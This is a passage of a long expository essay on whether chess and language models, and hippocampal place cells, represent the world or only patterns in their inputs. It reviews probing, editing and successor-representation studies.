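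The evidence is weaker for the claim that the models represent board positions. The models in the comparison had learned from only 20,000 games, and those trained on random games still made illegal predictions between 27 and 38 per cent of the time. The compared models had also learned to predict the same kind of data, and the comparison used their last layer, where activations should reflect the predictions most directly. Two models that represented only the likely next moves could therefore have similar activations. Neighbouring squares might have similar codes because they tend to become legal moves at similar times. A stronger test would compare middle layers on different boards that allow the same moves.

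### Illegal moves in chess

Even a very accurate network can fail on positions that an opponent chooses carefully. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 transformers on lists of chess moves. On ordinary test games, the networks with the largest training sets produced legal moves between 99.75 and 99.98 per cent of the time. The researchers then had a program play White against each network, always choosing the legal move that made the network most likely to reply with an illegal one.

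The program forced an illegal move in 97 per cent of games against a network trained on 10 million random games to predict the next token. Against a network trained on 16 million human games, it did so in just under 40 per cent of games, but this rose to 86 per cent when play began with 60 random moves. The second network's earlier success had depended partly on seeing familiar kinds of positions.

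These failures show that the networks don't follow the rules of chess reliably, but the networks may still represent the board. A network can make an illegal move because it misplaces a piece, applies the rules wrongly to a correct board, or doesn't use the board at all.

Balogh and Jelasity tried to distinguish these explanations by training linear probes to read the board from the last layer. They then had another program choose moves to make the probe's board as inaccurate as possible. The program was much better at this than at forcing the network into illegal moves. When it did force an illegal move from the network trained on random games, the probe's board also ruled out that move 86 per cent of the time. The last layer therefore often contained enough information to avoid the mistake, but the network's output did not reflect that information.

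They also compared the change in activations that would improve the probe's board with the change that would improve the predicted move. The two directions were almost at right angles, even in networks trained to predict the board and the moves together. They concluded that the board the probe reads has little causal role in most of the models.

This is good evidence that the output step uses little of the board information in the last layer, but weaker evidence about earlier layers, where the network might already have used the board to compute its move. In Othello, Hazineh and colleagues' edits worked in the middle layers but not in the last two. Editing the middle layers of the chess networks would show whether their board representations affect the moves there too.

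## Do language models represent the world or patterns in text?

Anyone who knows the rules can work out an Othello board exactly from the list of moves. Text corresponds only roughly to the world, so researchers have a better chance than with Othello of finding out whether a language model's activations match the world or the way people write about it.

### Colours, places and dates

One of the findings that started the debate concerned colour. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) placed 18 common colour terms, such as "violet" and "olive", in a colour space where distance reflects how different two colours look to people. They ranked pairs of terms by similarity, once in the colour space and once in a language model's activations, and scored how well the two rankings agreed. A score of 1 means complete agreement, and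 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

The language model BERT scored 0.24 at its best layer when the terms appeared in simple sentences. But fastText, a much simpler program that gives each word one fixed vector, scored 0.23, and statistics about which words occur within three places of each term scored 0.17. BERT did somewhat better when the researchers fitted a linear map from its activations to the colour space. After they subtracted the score of a map fitted to shuffled colours, BERT's map accounted for 76 per cent of the variation, compared with 72 per cent for fastText and 71 per cent for the word statistics.

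Abdou and colleagues also found that colour terms that often occur in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" and "Black Death", matched perceived colour less well. The "red" in "Red Army" doesn't describe how something looks. So where the way a term is used differs from the colour it names, the models' arrangement of terms seems to follow usage, although 18 terms is a small sample.

Two years later, in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the names of 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures through the Llama-2 language models. They trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude and each person's year of death from the models' activations. For names the probes had not seen, the predictions for the largest model accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in coordinates and 84 per cent in years of death. The figure for coordinates within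 New York City was only 36 per cent. They concluded that such models learn "rich spatiotemporal representations of the real world".

Gurnee and Tegmark themselves point out a possible flaw. Suppose the model has a separate direction in activation space for each country but no information about where the countries are. The probe can learn during training to assign a latitude of 36 degrees to the direction for Japan, zero to the direction for Kenya, and so on. It will then put every place at the centre of its country, producing a map from geographic information that only the probe has learned.

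To check for this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes without any places from one country and tested them on that country. They measured the error for each place as the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. For the largest model, this error rose from 7 to 16 per cent when the country was left out, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others but in the wrong spot. They call this weak evidence for a real map, because directions for larger regions, such as continents, could have the same effect.

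These findings bore on Bender and Koller's (2020) argument, in *Climbing towards NLU*, that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn meaning. In their thought experiment, two English speakers on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns to predict the replies, and eventually cuts the cable and impersonates one of the speakers. It can manage small talk, but when the other speaker is fleeing from a bear and asks how to make a weapon from sticks, it has no idea what to say, because it has never connected any word with a thing. Today's language models can answer such questions sensibly, so the octopus is a poor guide to what these systems can do. But the question of what their internal states represent remains, since the octopus might predict the messages perfectly without representing anything about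 the islands.

### How much fixed word vectors can do

*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) tested simpler word vectors on Gurnee and Tegmark's places and people, which Gurnee and Tegmark had not done. GloVe gives each word a fixed vector based on the words that occur near it, and Barenholtz averaged the vectors for names with several words. Wikipedia2Vec has a vector for each Wikipedia article, so London in England and London in Ontario have different ones. No network processes the name in either case. The table gives the R² of linear probes, which is the share of variation that their predictions account for.

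| Vectors | R² for latitude and longitude | Typical error for places | R² for year of death | Typical error for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.48 and 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one per article | 0.79 and 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 and 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

Knowing only which country each place is in is enough to get a high R². Always guessing the average position of that country's places would score 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Most of Llama's advantage over the word vectors comes from putting places in the right country and people in the right century.

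Word use gives many clues about which country a place is in. GloVe's vectors for places farther east tend to be closer to British spellings such as "organising", while those for places farther west tend to be closer to the names of American universities. A probe can estimate longitude from these associations, even though they are about spelling and universities rather than location.

Llama's activations contain some information about where places are within a country. When Barenholtz removed everything that linearly identified the country, the probe could no longer locate places on the globe, but a probe trained on what was left still partly recovered their positions within each country, with correlations of about 0.5. Also removing what the activations shared with the word vectors lowered these correlations only to about 0.4. So Llama contains geographical information beyond what these vectors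 provide, but this information could come from subtler patterns in text.

A good map might also allow a probe to place a continent left out of its training data. None of the language models or word vectors passed this test. When Barenholtz left out a continent, the predictions for its places were worse than guessing their average position. Llama might still have its own map, since a probe needs examples from a region to learn how that map lines up with latitude and longitude. But in that case, accurate predictions for regions in the training data don't show that Llama has a map.

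### Why the months form a circle

It is surprising that word counts contain anything like a map. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why. They start with Pᵢⱼ, the probability that words i and j occur near each other, and compare it with PᵢPⱼ, what it would be if the two words occurred independently:

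Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ).

M is 0 if the words occur together as often as chance would predict, 1 if they do so three times as often, and −2 if they never do.

A word-embedding program such as word2vec gives each word a vector, and in effect it chooses the vectors so that multiplying two of them together approximately gives the entry of M for those words. It has far fewer numbers per word than M has columns, so it keeps only the strongest patterns in M. A pattern here is a list φ with one number for each word, such that multiplying it by M gives the same list multiplied by a constant λ. (Mathematicians call φ an eigenvector and λ its eigenvalue.) The patterns with the largest λ, ignoring signs, are the strongest, and word i's coordinate for a pattern is

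φᵢ√|λ|.

Now suppose that M depends only on how far apart two months are. March and May then have the same value as September and November. Karkada and colleagues found that this is approximately true in Wikipedia. Call the value for months d apart C(d), and place the months 30 degrees apart around a circle. We can check that the wave cos θ, where θ is a month's angle, is one of the patterns. To multiply it by M, we add up the wave's values at all twelve months, each weighted by C. The month d places earlier and the month d places later have the same weight, so together they contribute

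C(d)cos(θ − 30°d) + C(d)cos(θ + 30°d) = 2C(d)cos(30°d) × cos θ.

Every pair of months contributes a multiple of cos θ, so the total is a multiple of cos θ too, as the definition of a pattern requires. The same is true of sin θ. For both waves, the constant is

λ = C(0) + 2[C(1)cos 30° + C(2)cos 60° + … + C(5)cos 150°] + C(6)cos 180°.

For example, let C(0) be 1 and let C halve with each month of separation, down to 1/64 for months half a year apart. Then λ is about 1.98 for waves that complete one cycle a year, 0.98 for two cycles and 0.61 for three, so the slowest waves are the strongest. A constant pattern is stronger still, but it only shifts all the months together. The squares of each wave's twelve values must add up to 1, so we divide the values by √6. A month's first two coordinates are therefore √(1.98/6), or 0.575, times cos θ and sin θ.

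| Month | Angle | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 0° | 0.575 | 0 |
| February | 30° | 0.498 | 0.288 |
| April | 90° | 0 | 0.575 |
| July | 180° | −0.575 | 0 |
| October | 270° | 0 | −0.575 |

These points lie on a circle in calendar order, although the calculation used only how often words occur together.

Years don't repeat, so they form an open curve instead of a circle, but their patterns are still waves. A linear probe can read dates from these waves because a weighted sum of enough of them can approximate a straight line, as in a Fourier series, and the probe only has to find the weights. Karkada and colleagues calculate that doubling the number of waves roughly halves the squared error for a single dimension such as time. For places, which vary in two dimensions, halving the squared error takes about four times as many waves.

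The proofs concern word embeddings, but Karkada and colleagues also examined a language model, Gemma 2 2B. Its activations for the months formed a circle in calendar order, those for years formed a similar curve, and those for American states varied gradually across the map, much as the theory predicts.

The match with the calendar is imperfect. Years such as 1735, 1835 and 1935 have similar activations in Gemma because it processes numbers one digit at a time. In the word embeddings, the curve of years has kinks at the two world wars, which are the subject of a great many Wikipedia articles. "May" lies off the circle of months because it is also a verb. The calendar has none of these irregularities, so they come from the text or from how the model processes it. But in Gemma, the distortion of "May" fades from layer to layer if the sentence makes clear that it means the month, so the model's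 activations depend on a word's meaning in context, which a single fixed vector cannot capture.

### Deleting what the text says about pairs of months

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle simply copies how often the months occur together by removing that information. They describe this as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but they actually left the text alone and set the matrix entry for every pair of months to 0, as if the months occurred independently. They then computed a vector of 1,000 numbers for each of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the similarities between their vectors closely matched the values they had deleted.

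They explain this with a hidden variable, the time of year. Many words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often in passages about winter, so it occurs with "December" more than with "August", and the opposite is true of "beach". Suppose each word i has a season tᵢ when it is most common, and its probability at time t is

P(i | t) = P(i)[1 + g(t − tᵢ)],

where g is largest at zero and falls off on either side. If words depend on each other only through the season, averaging over the year gives

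P(i, j) = P(i)P(j)[1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)],

where K depends only on how far apart the two words' seasons are. So the whole seasonal vocabulary has the same symmetry as the months, and its yearly wave is a strong pattern in M. The researchers deleted only 144 of the matrix's 625 million entries, which hardly affects a pattern supported by so many words.

They checked this by keeping only the months and ten seasonal words, still with no information about pairs of months, and the circle reappeared. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", the months ended up in the wrong order.

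The experiment rules out the view that the circle reflects only how often the months occur with each other. It doesn't establish that the vectors represent the seasons, even though a season is something in the world and explains why so many words pattern together. The program received only word counts, and how often "ski" occurs with "December" is as much a fact about text as how often "November" does. The result is therefore compatible with a broader view on which the circle is still about text, but reflects how the whole vocabulary occurs together.

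The explanation concerns where the circle comes from. Seasons affect what people do, which affects what they write, which affects the counts. As in the example of the dog, the light and the retina, the first link in this chain is not automatically what the last one represents.

The hidden variable may be the season that writers usually associate with a month, rather than the actual season. July is in winter in Sydney, but if most English text about July describes northern summers, the word will be closer to "beach" than to "ski". A language model could correct for this when a sentence mentions Sydney. Researchers could test whether it does by comparing its activations for "July in Sydney" and "July in Boston" with those for summer and winter.

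The deletion result therefore favours neither the world nor the text. Structure alone cannot settle the question, because the circle matches both the calendar and the word counts. The requirement that a world model be "learned" would exclude a circle that a network received in its input, but a language model's input is tokens, not a table of counts. On Shea's view, what matters is how the network uses the circle. Karkada and colleagues cite work suggesting that language models use wave-like codes for sums such as finding the month five months after November. If a model does this, the order of the calendar explains its success more directly than how often "November" and "April" occur together. The model might use the same activations differently when choosing between "ski" and "beach".

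### Moving cities on the internal map

*More than Correlation* (Chen, Gan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether language models use their internal representations of location by editing them. The researchers adjusted GPT-Neo's activation at the end of a city's name in 80 small steps, so that a probe's estimate of the city's latitude and longitude moved closer to the truth. The remaining layers then completed a sentence containing the words "is located in the country of". Accuracy improved by only 0.18 percentage points. When the researchers moved the estimate away from the truth, accuracy fell by about 50 percentage points, to nearly zero.

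Chen and colleagues suggest that better coordinates hardly helped because the network was already close to the best it could do. But making the coordinates worse cut accuracy by 50 points to nearly zero, so about half the network's answers had been wrong before the edit, and it had plenty of room to improve. If it relied on latitude and longitude to find the country, correcting them should have fixed more of those mistakes, unless the coordinates were already accurate enough. The fall in accuracy is also hard to interpret, because after 80 steps away from the truth, the activations may have been unlike anything the later layers normally receive, and almost any task might have suffered.

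Chen and colleagues got better evidence from a more specific edit. They trained a classifier to name a city's country from the network's last layer, then moved Tokyo's activation in an earlier layer towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires. The classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, but not by enough to change its answer. Random changes to the activations had no such effect on the classifier's accuracy.

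One of Williams's two criticisms of the study is that it scored answers by whether they were true, although the models had learned only to predict text. This may make little difference, since the true country is usually also the most probable next word. But it could matter for a city such as London, Ontario, which shares its name with a much more famous place.

Williams's other, more serious criticism is that the researchers changed only the match with real geography and never tested a rival. Moving Tokyo towards Buenos Aires may also move it away from the words people use about Japan and towards those they use about Argentina. Barenholtz's results make this more plausible, because in the models he tested, nearly everything a coordinate probe read depended on which country a place was in. Chen and colleagues' edit may simply have made Tokyo look less Japanese, with latitude and longitude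 playing no part.

An edit that kept the country the same would avoid this problem. For example, researchers could move the model's representation of St Petersburg towards the coordinates of Vladivostok and ask the model which sea is nearest to St Petersburg. A model that uses a map should switch from the Baltic to the Sea of Japan and still say that the city is in Russia. Even if it did, the researchers would have to check that they had not just moved the activation towards words associated with Vladivostok.

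### Where facts and usage differ

Williams proposes strengthening the match with the facts and the match with usage separately, to see which helps the model more. This test needs cases where the two differ, such as Sydney and Canberra. Another is "Nigeria", which probably occurs more often with "Lagos" than with the capital, Abuja. Researchers could also weaken each match, which should do more harm if the model exploits that match.

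A language model that correctly names Canberra as the capital of Australia might represent the world or only patterns in text. Its answer shows that it does more than pick the city that occurs most often with the country's name. But many sentences in its training text state that Canberra is the capital, so a model that had learned only patterns in text could also answer correctly if those patterns were richer than counts of word pairs. As we allow richer patterns, they follow the facts more closely, and the two accounts make different predictions in fewer cases.

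Negation can show whether a model has learned a fact or only an association between two names. A model that has learned only the association should give the second name about the same probability whether a sentence affirms the fact or denies it. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024) reports experiments in which researchers trained LLaMA 3 and Gemma further on invented facts. The models mostly learned the association from text in which the names appeared together, and learned the fact more easily from text that only implied it. The same kind of network can apparently learn either, depending on the text it is trained on.

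A model may also lack a single store of facts that it uses for every purpose. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) examines whether models that can use a fact, such as France's capital, in one kind of question can also use it in others. When models could use a fact to complete a sentence, they could use it in each of the other formats 62 to 94 per cent of the time. When they could use it in a multiple-choice question, they could use it in each of the other formats only 3 to 42 per cent of the time, except for judging whether a statement was true. If different activations support different kinds of answer, some may match the facts while others match associations between words.

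Work on spatial reasoning suggests the same conclusion. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) reports that interventions on spatial features in the middle layers reliably changed models' answers, so the answers depended on those features. But the features for object relations, orientation and coordinates overlapped little, whereas an animal's cognitive map supports many spatial tasks at once.

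Other experiments use scenes that exist only in the prompt. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) found a three-dimensional part of the activation space that tracked objects' relative positions, such as above or to the left. Steering the activations within it changed the model's description as intended 74.3 per cent of the time. General word statistics cannot determine whether a particular cup is to the left of a particular lamp, so the model must have derived this from the prompt. The cup and lamp are not real, so the activations seem to match the situation the text describes rather than a pattern of word use or a part of the actual world.

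The same candidate could also apply to capitals. Suppose a model reads a story in which Melbourne has become the capital of Australia, then has to complete a sentence about the prime minister's trip to the capital.

| What the activations match | City |
|---|---|
| The actual capital | Canberra |
| The city that occurs most often with "Australia" | Sydney |
| The capital in the story | Melbourne |

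To continue the story well, the model has to arrive at Melbourne by its last layers. Earlier layers might represent Canberra, Sydney or both, and researchers could remove each representation in turn to see whether the model's output depends on it. None of the studies above does this. If removing Canberra made the model worse at answering questions about the real Australia but did not affect how it continued the story, that would be good evidence that the model represents the actual capital separately from the one in the story.

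## Do place cells map space or predict where the animal will go?

A language model's activations may match the world only because they match text. Place cells in the hippocampus, a brain region that supports memory and navigation, raise the same problem. Each cell fires when the animal is in a particular place, so the cells' firing matches the layout of the room. But it may also match how the animal usually moves around the room, and that could explain why it matches the layout.

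### The case for a spatial map

Rats with hippocampal damage do badly in mazes and keep behaving the same way when their surroundings change drastically. In *The hippocampus as a spatial map*, O'Keefe and Dostrovsky (1971) suggested that such rats have lost a neural system that provides a map of their environment. According to the British Psychological Society, they inserted microelectrodes into the brains of 23 rats to find out what hippocampal cells do as a rat moves around. Their observations led to the discovery of place cells, and O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel developed the map idea into a general theory in a 1978 book.

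The area in which a place cell fires is its place field. In an open room the field is roughly circular, and the cell fires fastest near the centre. Different cells have different fields, so researchers can work out where a rat is from which of its cells are firing. *Neural Representation* lists odours, sounds, rewards and goals among the things besides location that affect place cells.

Cells with neighbouring fields fire together more often than cells with distant fields, so how closely two cells fire together corresponds to how close their places are. This is an exploited correspondence only if the brain uses the relation among the cells, and the best evidence that it does comes from replay. When a rat pauses or sleeps, its place cells sometimes fire in the order in which the rat would cross their fields on a journey. A whole sequence lasts only about 50 to 100 milliseconds, according to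 *Is there a pilot in the brain?* The rat is not moving through those places at the time, so the order must come from connections among the cells or from their inputs.

The brain may use these sequences to plan routes. *What is memory?* describes sequences that run forwards along the coming route before a familiar journey and backwards after it. Researchers have used the sequences to predict which way an animal will go. The animal's spatial working memory suffers if, just before a choice, researchers cut short the bursts of activity that contain the sequences.

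Some sequences even cover places the animal has only seen. *Hippocampal place cells construct reward related sequences through unexplored space* reports such sequences for a maze arm that held food and that the rats had not yet entered. The rats later preferred that arm, but sequences led away from the food about as often as towards it, which is harder to explain as planning. Pfeiffer (2018) warns in *The content of hippocampal "replay"* that replay may help guide behaviour or may merely reflect groups of cells that were already connected.

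### The successor representation

Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman (2017), in *The hippocampus as a predictive map*, propose that a place cell encodes how much the animal can expect to visit the cell's place in the near future. They start from the problem of choosing actions that lead to reward. Suppose an animal stores how often it can expect to visit each place from any other place. It can then work out how good its current place is by multiplying the expected visits to each place by the reward there and adding up the results. If the food moves, the animal needs to update only the rewards.

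The table of expected visits is the successor representation. Let T(s, s′) be the probability that an animal in place s moves to place s′ in one step. Let γ be a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later visits, so that a visit t steps ahead counts as γᵗ. The probability of going from s to s′ in exactly t steps is the corresponding entry of Tᵗ, so the table is

M = I + γT + γ²T² + … = (I − γT)⁻¹.

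The identity matrix I counts the animal's current place. The sum works like the ordinary series 1 + x + x² + … = 1/(1 − x). Each row of M gives the firing of all the cells when the animal is in one place. Each column gives one cell's firing in every place, which is its place field.

Take three places in a row and let γ be 0.5. An animal wanders at random, going left or right from the middle with equal probability and turning back at either end. Write l, m and r for the firing of the middle place's cell when the animal is on the left, in the middle and on the right. From either end, the next step leads to the middle, so l = r = 0.5m. In the middle, the current visit counts as 1 and the next step leads to one of the ends, so

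m = 1 + 0.5(0.5l + 0.5r) = 1 + 0.25m.

This gives m = 1.33 and l = r = 0.67. If the animal instead always runs from left to right and stops at the end, it never returns to the middle from the right, so r = 0, m = 1 and l = 0.5. The table also includes a case where the animal wanders but a wall separates the middle from the right.

| How the animal moves | Cell's firing on the left | In the middle | On the right |
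|---|---|---|---|
| Wanders at random | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| Always runs from left to right, then stops | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Wanders at random, with a wall between middle and right | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0 |

The first row shows an ordinary place field, with a peak in the middle and equal firing on either side. If the animal were wandering, a recording of this cell could not show whether it represented the middle place or expected visits to it. In the second row, the layout is the same but the field leans towards the side from which the animal approaches. The layout alone does not explain that change, so the two possibilities can be distinguished when the animal has a strong habit.

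The wall is a less decisive test, because it also makes the route between the middle and the right longer or impossible. A map of walking distances would therefore change too, although a map of straight-line distances would not. The candidates also coincide when γ is close to 0, whatever the animal's habits, because M is then almost equal to I and each cell fires only in its own place.

The match with space may therefore be a by-product of prediction. According to *A framework for uniting space and time in the mind and brain* (2025), a successor representation can contain knowledge of space without encoding anything inherently spatial. Its example is a living room, where your next move is much more likely to take you one step to the left than four. A record of such probabilities reflects distance, much as word counts reflect the order of the months. But the predictions could also come from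 a map of space, since an animal with a map of distances could use it to estimate where a wandering animal is likely to go.

The difference would affect how well an animal finds food. If food appears in the middle while an animal with the left-to-right habit is at the right-hand end, the animal's successor representation gives the food's location a weight of 0. A spatial map would show that the food is only one step away.

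### Habits, walls and rewards

Stachenfeld and colleagues compared their account with two spatial ones, in which a cell's firing depends on the animal's distance from the centre of the cell's field, measured either in a straight line or along the shortest walkable path. They simulated all three and checked how well each matched existing recordings by other researchers.

The spatial and predictive accounts differ most clearly when an animal travels mostly in one direction. Mehta and colleagues (2000) had rats run repeatedly in one direction along a narrow track. The rats' place fields were roughly symmetric at first, then stretched backwards, so that the cells began to fire earlier in each run. The successor representation produced the same change when 90 per cent of the simulated moves went to the right. The two spatial accounts don't include the animal's habits, so they don't predict this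 stretch.

Alvernhe and colleagues (2011) blocked a path in a maze, forcing rats to take a detour. Place fields near the barrier changed more than those farther away. The successor representation predicts this because the barrier mainly affects which places the rat will soon visit. But a map of walkable paths would also change near the barrier, and so might the activity of a cell that responds to what the barrier looks like.

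The evidence on reward is mixed. Hollup and colleagues had rats swim around a ring-shaped pool of cloudy water to find a hidden platform. The section with the platform contained the centres of more place fields than any other, and the section just before it contained the second most. A predictive code can explain this, since the rats spent more time near the platform and usually approached it from the same side. But a predictive code also implies that fields near the platform should be larger, and they were about the same size as fields elsewhere. Stachenfeld and colleagues therefore call their account of reward incomplete.

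*Rapid learning of predictive maps with STDP and theta phase precession* (George, de Cothi and colleagues, 2023) proposes how cells might learn such a code. Place cells fire in rapid sequences as an animal moves. If connections strengthen whenever one cell fires just before another, they come to reflect which places usually follow which.

### Locked doors

Duvelle, Grieves and colleagues (2021), in *Hippocampal place cells encode global location but not connectivity*, changed the possible routes through an environment without changing its layout. Five rats moved between four identical boxes, arranged in a square, by pushing through swinging doors. The researchers could lock a door from above, and a rat could not tell it was locked until it pushed. In some sequences of sessions they locked one door in both directions, and in others all four doors in one direction. They recorded 261 place cells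 in the first kind of sequence and 161 in the second.

The rats learned which doors were locked and pushed on them less often, even in the first quarter of the session. But their place cells' fields near the locked doors did not move, shrink or change in firing rate. When the researchers locked one door, only 3 of the 56 cells with a field near it changed in a pattern that could reflect the locking, and comparable changes were at least as common when all the doors stayed open. Duvelle and colleagues conclude that these cells provide a spatial map that does not explicitly include connections between places.

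The place cells came from CA1, the part of the hippocampus where researchers most often record them. To rule out changes in movement as an explanation, the main analyses used only periods when the rats were searching for food within a box. Duvelle and colleagues suggest that predictive effects may appear only when an animal's behaviour is more repetitive.

A second possible reply is that a rat searching a box is unlikely to go through a door in the next second or so, so a code that predicts only a short way ahead should barely change when someone locks the door. In the three-place example, suppose that the animal crosses between the middle and the right on only one step in ten, from either side. A wall then lowers the middle cell's firing on the right from 0.12 to 0, rather than from 0.67 as it would with ordinary wandering. This reply weakens the result as evidence against prediction, but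 only because a predictive code would then be hard to distinguish from a spatial map in these boxes.

*Constructing future behavior in the hippocampal formation through composition and replay* (2025) analysed recordings from a four-room maze whose doors locked partway through the experiment. New place fields appeared at a recently locked door after replay there. Averaging over all the cells near a door could hide this change if it occurred in only a few cells and only after replay. The finding doesn't clearly favour the successor representation, though, because the paper's own theory is that replay builds a map by combining known elements such as walls and rewards.

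Another difficulty is that M can be slow to learn. Each entry adds up visits over many future steps, so opening or closing one path can change many entries, and an animal learning them from experience has to travel the new routes repeatedly. *The Hippocampus Rapidly Integrates Sequence Representations During Novel Multistep Predictions* (2025) reports brain scans of people who had learned new transitions within familiar sequences of environments. The hippocampus integrated the new sequences quickly, whereas a standard successor representation would at first remain biased towards the old ones.

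### Finding a goal in changing mazes

If animals plan with a successor representation, their route choices should reflect it. In *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation*, de Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues (2022) tested nine rats in a real maze and 18 people in a virtual copy. The floor was a ten-by-ten grid of sections, and they removed some to block direct routes to a hidden goal. They used 25 layouts, with ten trials on each and 45 seconds per trial to reach the goal.

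They compared the routes with those of three learning programs:

- A model-free program stores which moves have led to reward from each place, but not how the places connect.
- A model-based program stores the connections and searches through possible routes.
- A successor program stores expected future visits and combines them with the location of the reward.

For each trial, de Cothi and colleagues calculated how probable the actual moves were under each program. The successor program fitted best on 70 per cent of the human trials and 60 per cent of the rat trials, although the model-based program reached the goal more often. So the successor program fitted best partly because rats and people made mistakes similar to the program's, such as going back to routes that had worked on earlier layouts.

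People seem to have used more than one method. In the first five trials on a new layout, their paths were closest to those of the model-based program. In the last five, when the routes were longer, their paths were closest to those of the successor program. Searching through routes takes effort, and de Cothi and colleagues suggest that people may stop doing it once a simpler method works well enough.

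This is good evidence about behaviour, but the researchers did not record from the brain. An animal could choose routes this way even if its place cells encoded only its location and the predictions were stored elsewhere. The comparison also leaves out an important alternative, a program that uses a map of distances and directions to work out shortcuts. All three programs instead learned about moves between neighbouring squares.

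### Single cells in the human brain

The successor representation applies to any sequence of states, so researchers can test it without moving anyone through space. *Human hippocampal and entorhinal neurons encode the temporal structure of experience* (Tacikowski, Kalender and colleagues, 2024) reports recordings from 17 people with epilepsy who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. The main analyses used 546 neurons in the hippocampus and the entorhinal cortex, which supplies much of the hippocampus's input.

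Each participant saw six pictures of people. The researchers had assigned one picture to each corner of a triangle and one to the middle of each side. Each side picture was linked to the two nearest corner pictures and to the other two side pictures. During six training phases, only linked pictures could follow each other. The participants did unrelated tasks, such as judging whether a picture was a mirror image, and none reported noticing a graph-like pattern.

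Cells that had preferred one picture began to respond more to the pictures linked to it. The researchers then measured how much the neurons' responses differed between each pair of pictures, and compared these differences with three distances: the number of links between the pictures, the straight-line distance on the triangle, and a distance based on expected future pictures. All three fitted better as training went on, but the predictive distance fitted best. In a final phase without the sequence rule, the predictive distance still fitted better than the number of links, but its advantage over straight-line distance was no longer statistically significant (P = 0.08).

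These results show that neurons in this part of the human brain learn the structure of a sequence, even when it has nothing to do with location. The results are weaker evidence against a spatial map, because the participants never saw the triangle and so had no layout to map. The same neurons could respond to space in one task and to the order of events in another.

The formula for M also doesn't fit every detail. Cells that preferred a corner picture responded differently to the far side picture than to the other two corners, which Tacikowski and colleagues interpret as a sign of prediction. But all three pictures are two links away from the preferred one. If each linked picture is equally likely to come next, the chance of seeing the preferred picture after any given number of steps is the same from all three, so M gives them equal values. The cells may still encode something about the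 future, but not simply the expected appearances of their preferred picture.

Predictive activity also occurs outside the hippocampus. In *Successor-like representation guides the prediction of future events in human visual cortex*, Ekman, Kusch and colleagues (2023) showed people a repeated sequence of four items and found signs of a successor-like code in both the hippocampus and early visual cortex.

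### A division between two regions

The strongest evidence for a predictive code in rodents now comes from the subiculum, which receives signals from CA1 and is the main output of the hippocampus. Many of its cells fire along walls or in corners. In *Subicular spatial codes arise from predictive mapping* (2026), Bennett, de Cothi and colleagues suggest that these cells predict the firing of place cells.

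In their model, φ(s) is a list of how strongly each simulated place cell fires at location s, and the subicular cells' firing is

ψ(s) = Mφ(s).

The model learned M from the recorded paths of rodents. Rats and mice tend to run along walls and rest in corners, so being near one part of a wall predicts being near other parts of it soon. The simulated subicular cells therefore had long fields beside walls, and some fired in several corners.

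The main alternative to the predictive model is that subicular cells are boundary vector cells, which respond to a wall at a particular distance and in a particular direction. Of 1,285 recorded cells, 41 per cent met the researchers' criterion for boundary vector cells, compared with 36 per cent of cells in the predictive model and 24 per cent (287 of 1,200) of simulated place cells without prediction. The article misprints the last figure as 13.9 per cent. The standard boundary model also spreads the cells' preferred directions evenly, but in the recordings they clustered at right angles to the walls, as the predictive model implies.

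Bennett and colleagues then compared the overall pattern of firing in each region with three models. They divided each cell's firing map into nine parts, measured how similar the parts were to each other, and correlated these similarities with those from the models.

| Model | Match with subiculum | Match with CA1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction learned from real paths | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Prediction learned from random paths | 0.85 | 0.87 |
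| Place cells without prediction | 0.79 | 0.81 |

Prediction from real paths fitted significantly better than either alternative in the subiculum, but not in CA1. This does not show that CA1 encodes only location, because the CA1 comparison used only 311 firing maps from eight rats, while the subiculum comparison used 2,425 maps from 14 animals. Also, when animals move freely in an open box, a short-range prediction looks like a spatial field.

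The models did suggest that CA1 looks less far ahead. With time steps of Δt, a discount factor γ corresponds to a horizon of

τ = −Δt / ln γ.

With steps of about 0.1 seconds, CA1 cells were best fitted by γ = 0.9, which gives a horizon of about 1 second, and subicular cells by γ = 0.995, which gives about 20 seconds. A rat exploring a box covers roughly the width of one place field in one or two seconds, so a cell that predicts the rat's location one second ahead will fire in almost the same area as one that represents its current location.

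Habits again provide a sharper test, because if a rat runs along a wall mostly in one direction, a predictive field should shift the other way. In the subiculum, the change in a field's position between two sessions had a correlation of −0.22 with the change in running direction, compared with −0.11 in CA1. Only the subiculum's correlation was significant, but with 147 cells there and 105 in CA1, the two correlations are too close to show that the regions differ.

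Lever (2026), who also co-authored the predictive study, gives an account based on boundaries and memory in *(Remembering) Vector Coding of Boundaries and Objects in the Subiculum*. Some boundary cells keep firing where a wall used to be, and Lever treats this as a form of memory. A slowly updated prediction could also cause this firing for a while. Having the animal run through the gap many times could distinguish the two explanations, because the firing should fade if it reflects a prediction but might persist if it reflects a memory of the wall.

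### Hidden states and past routes

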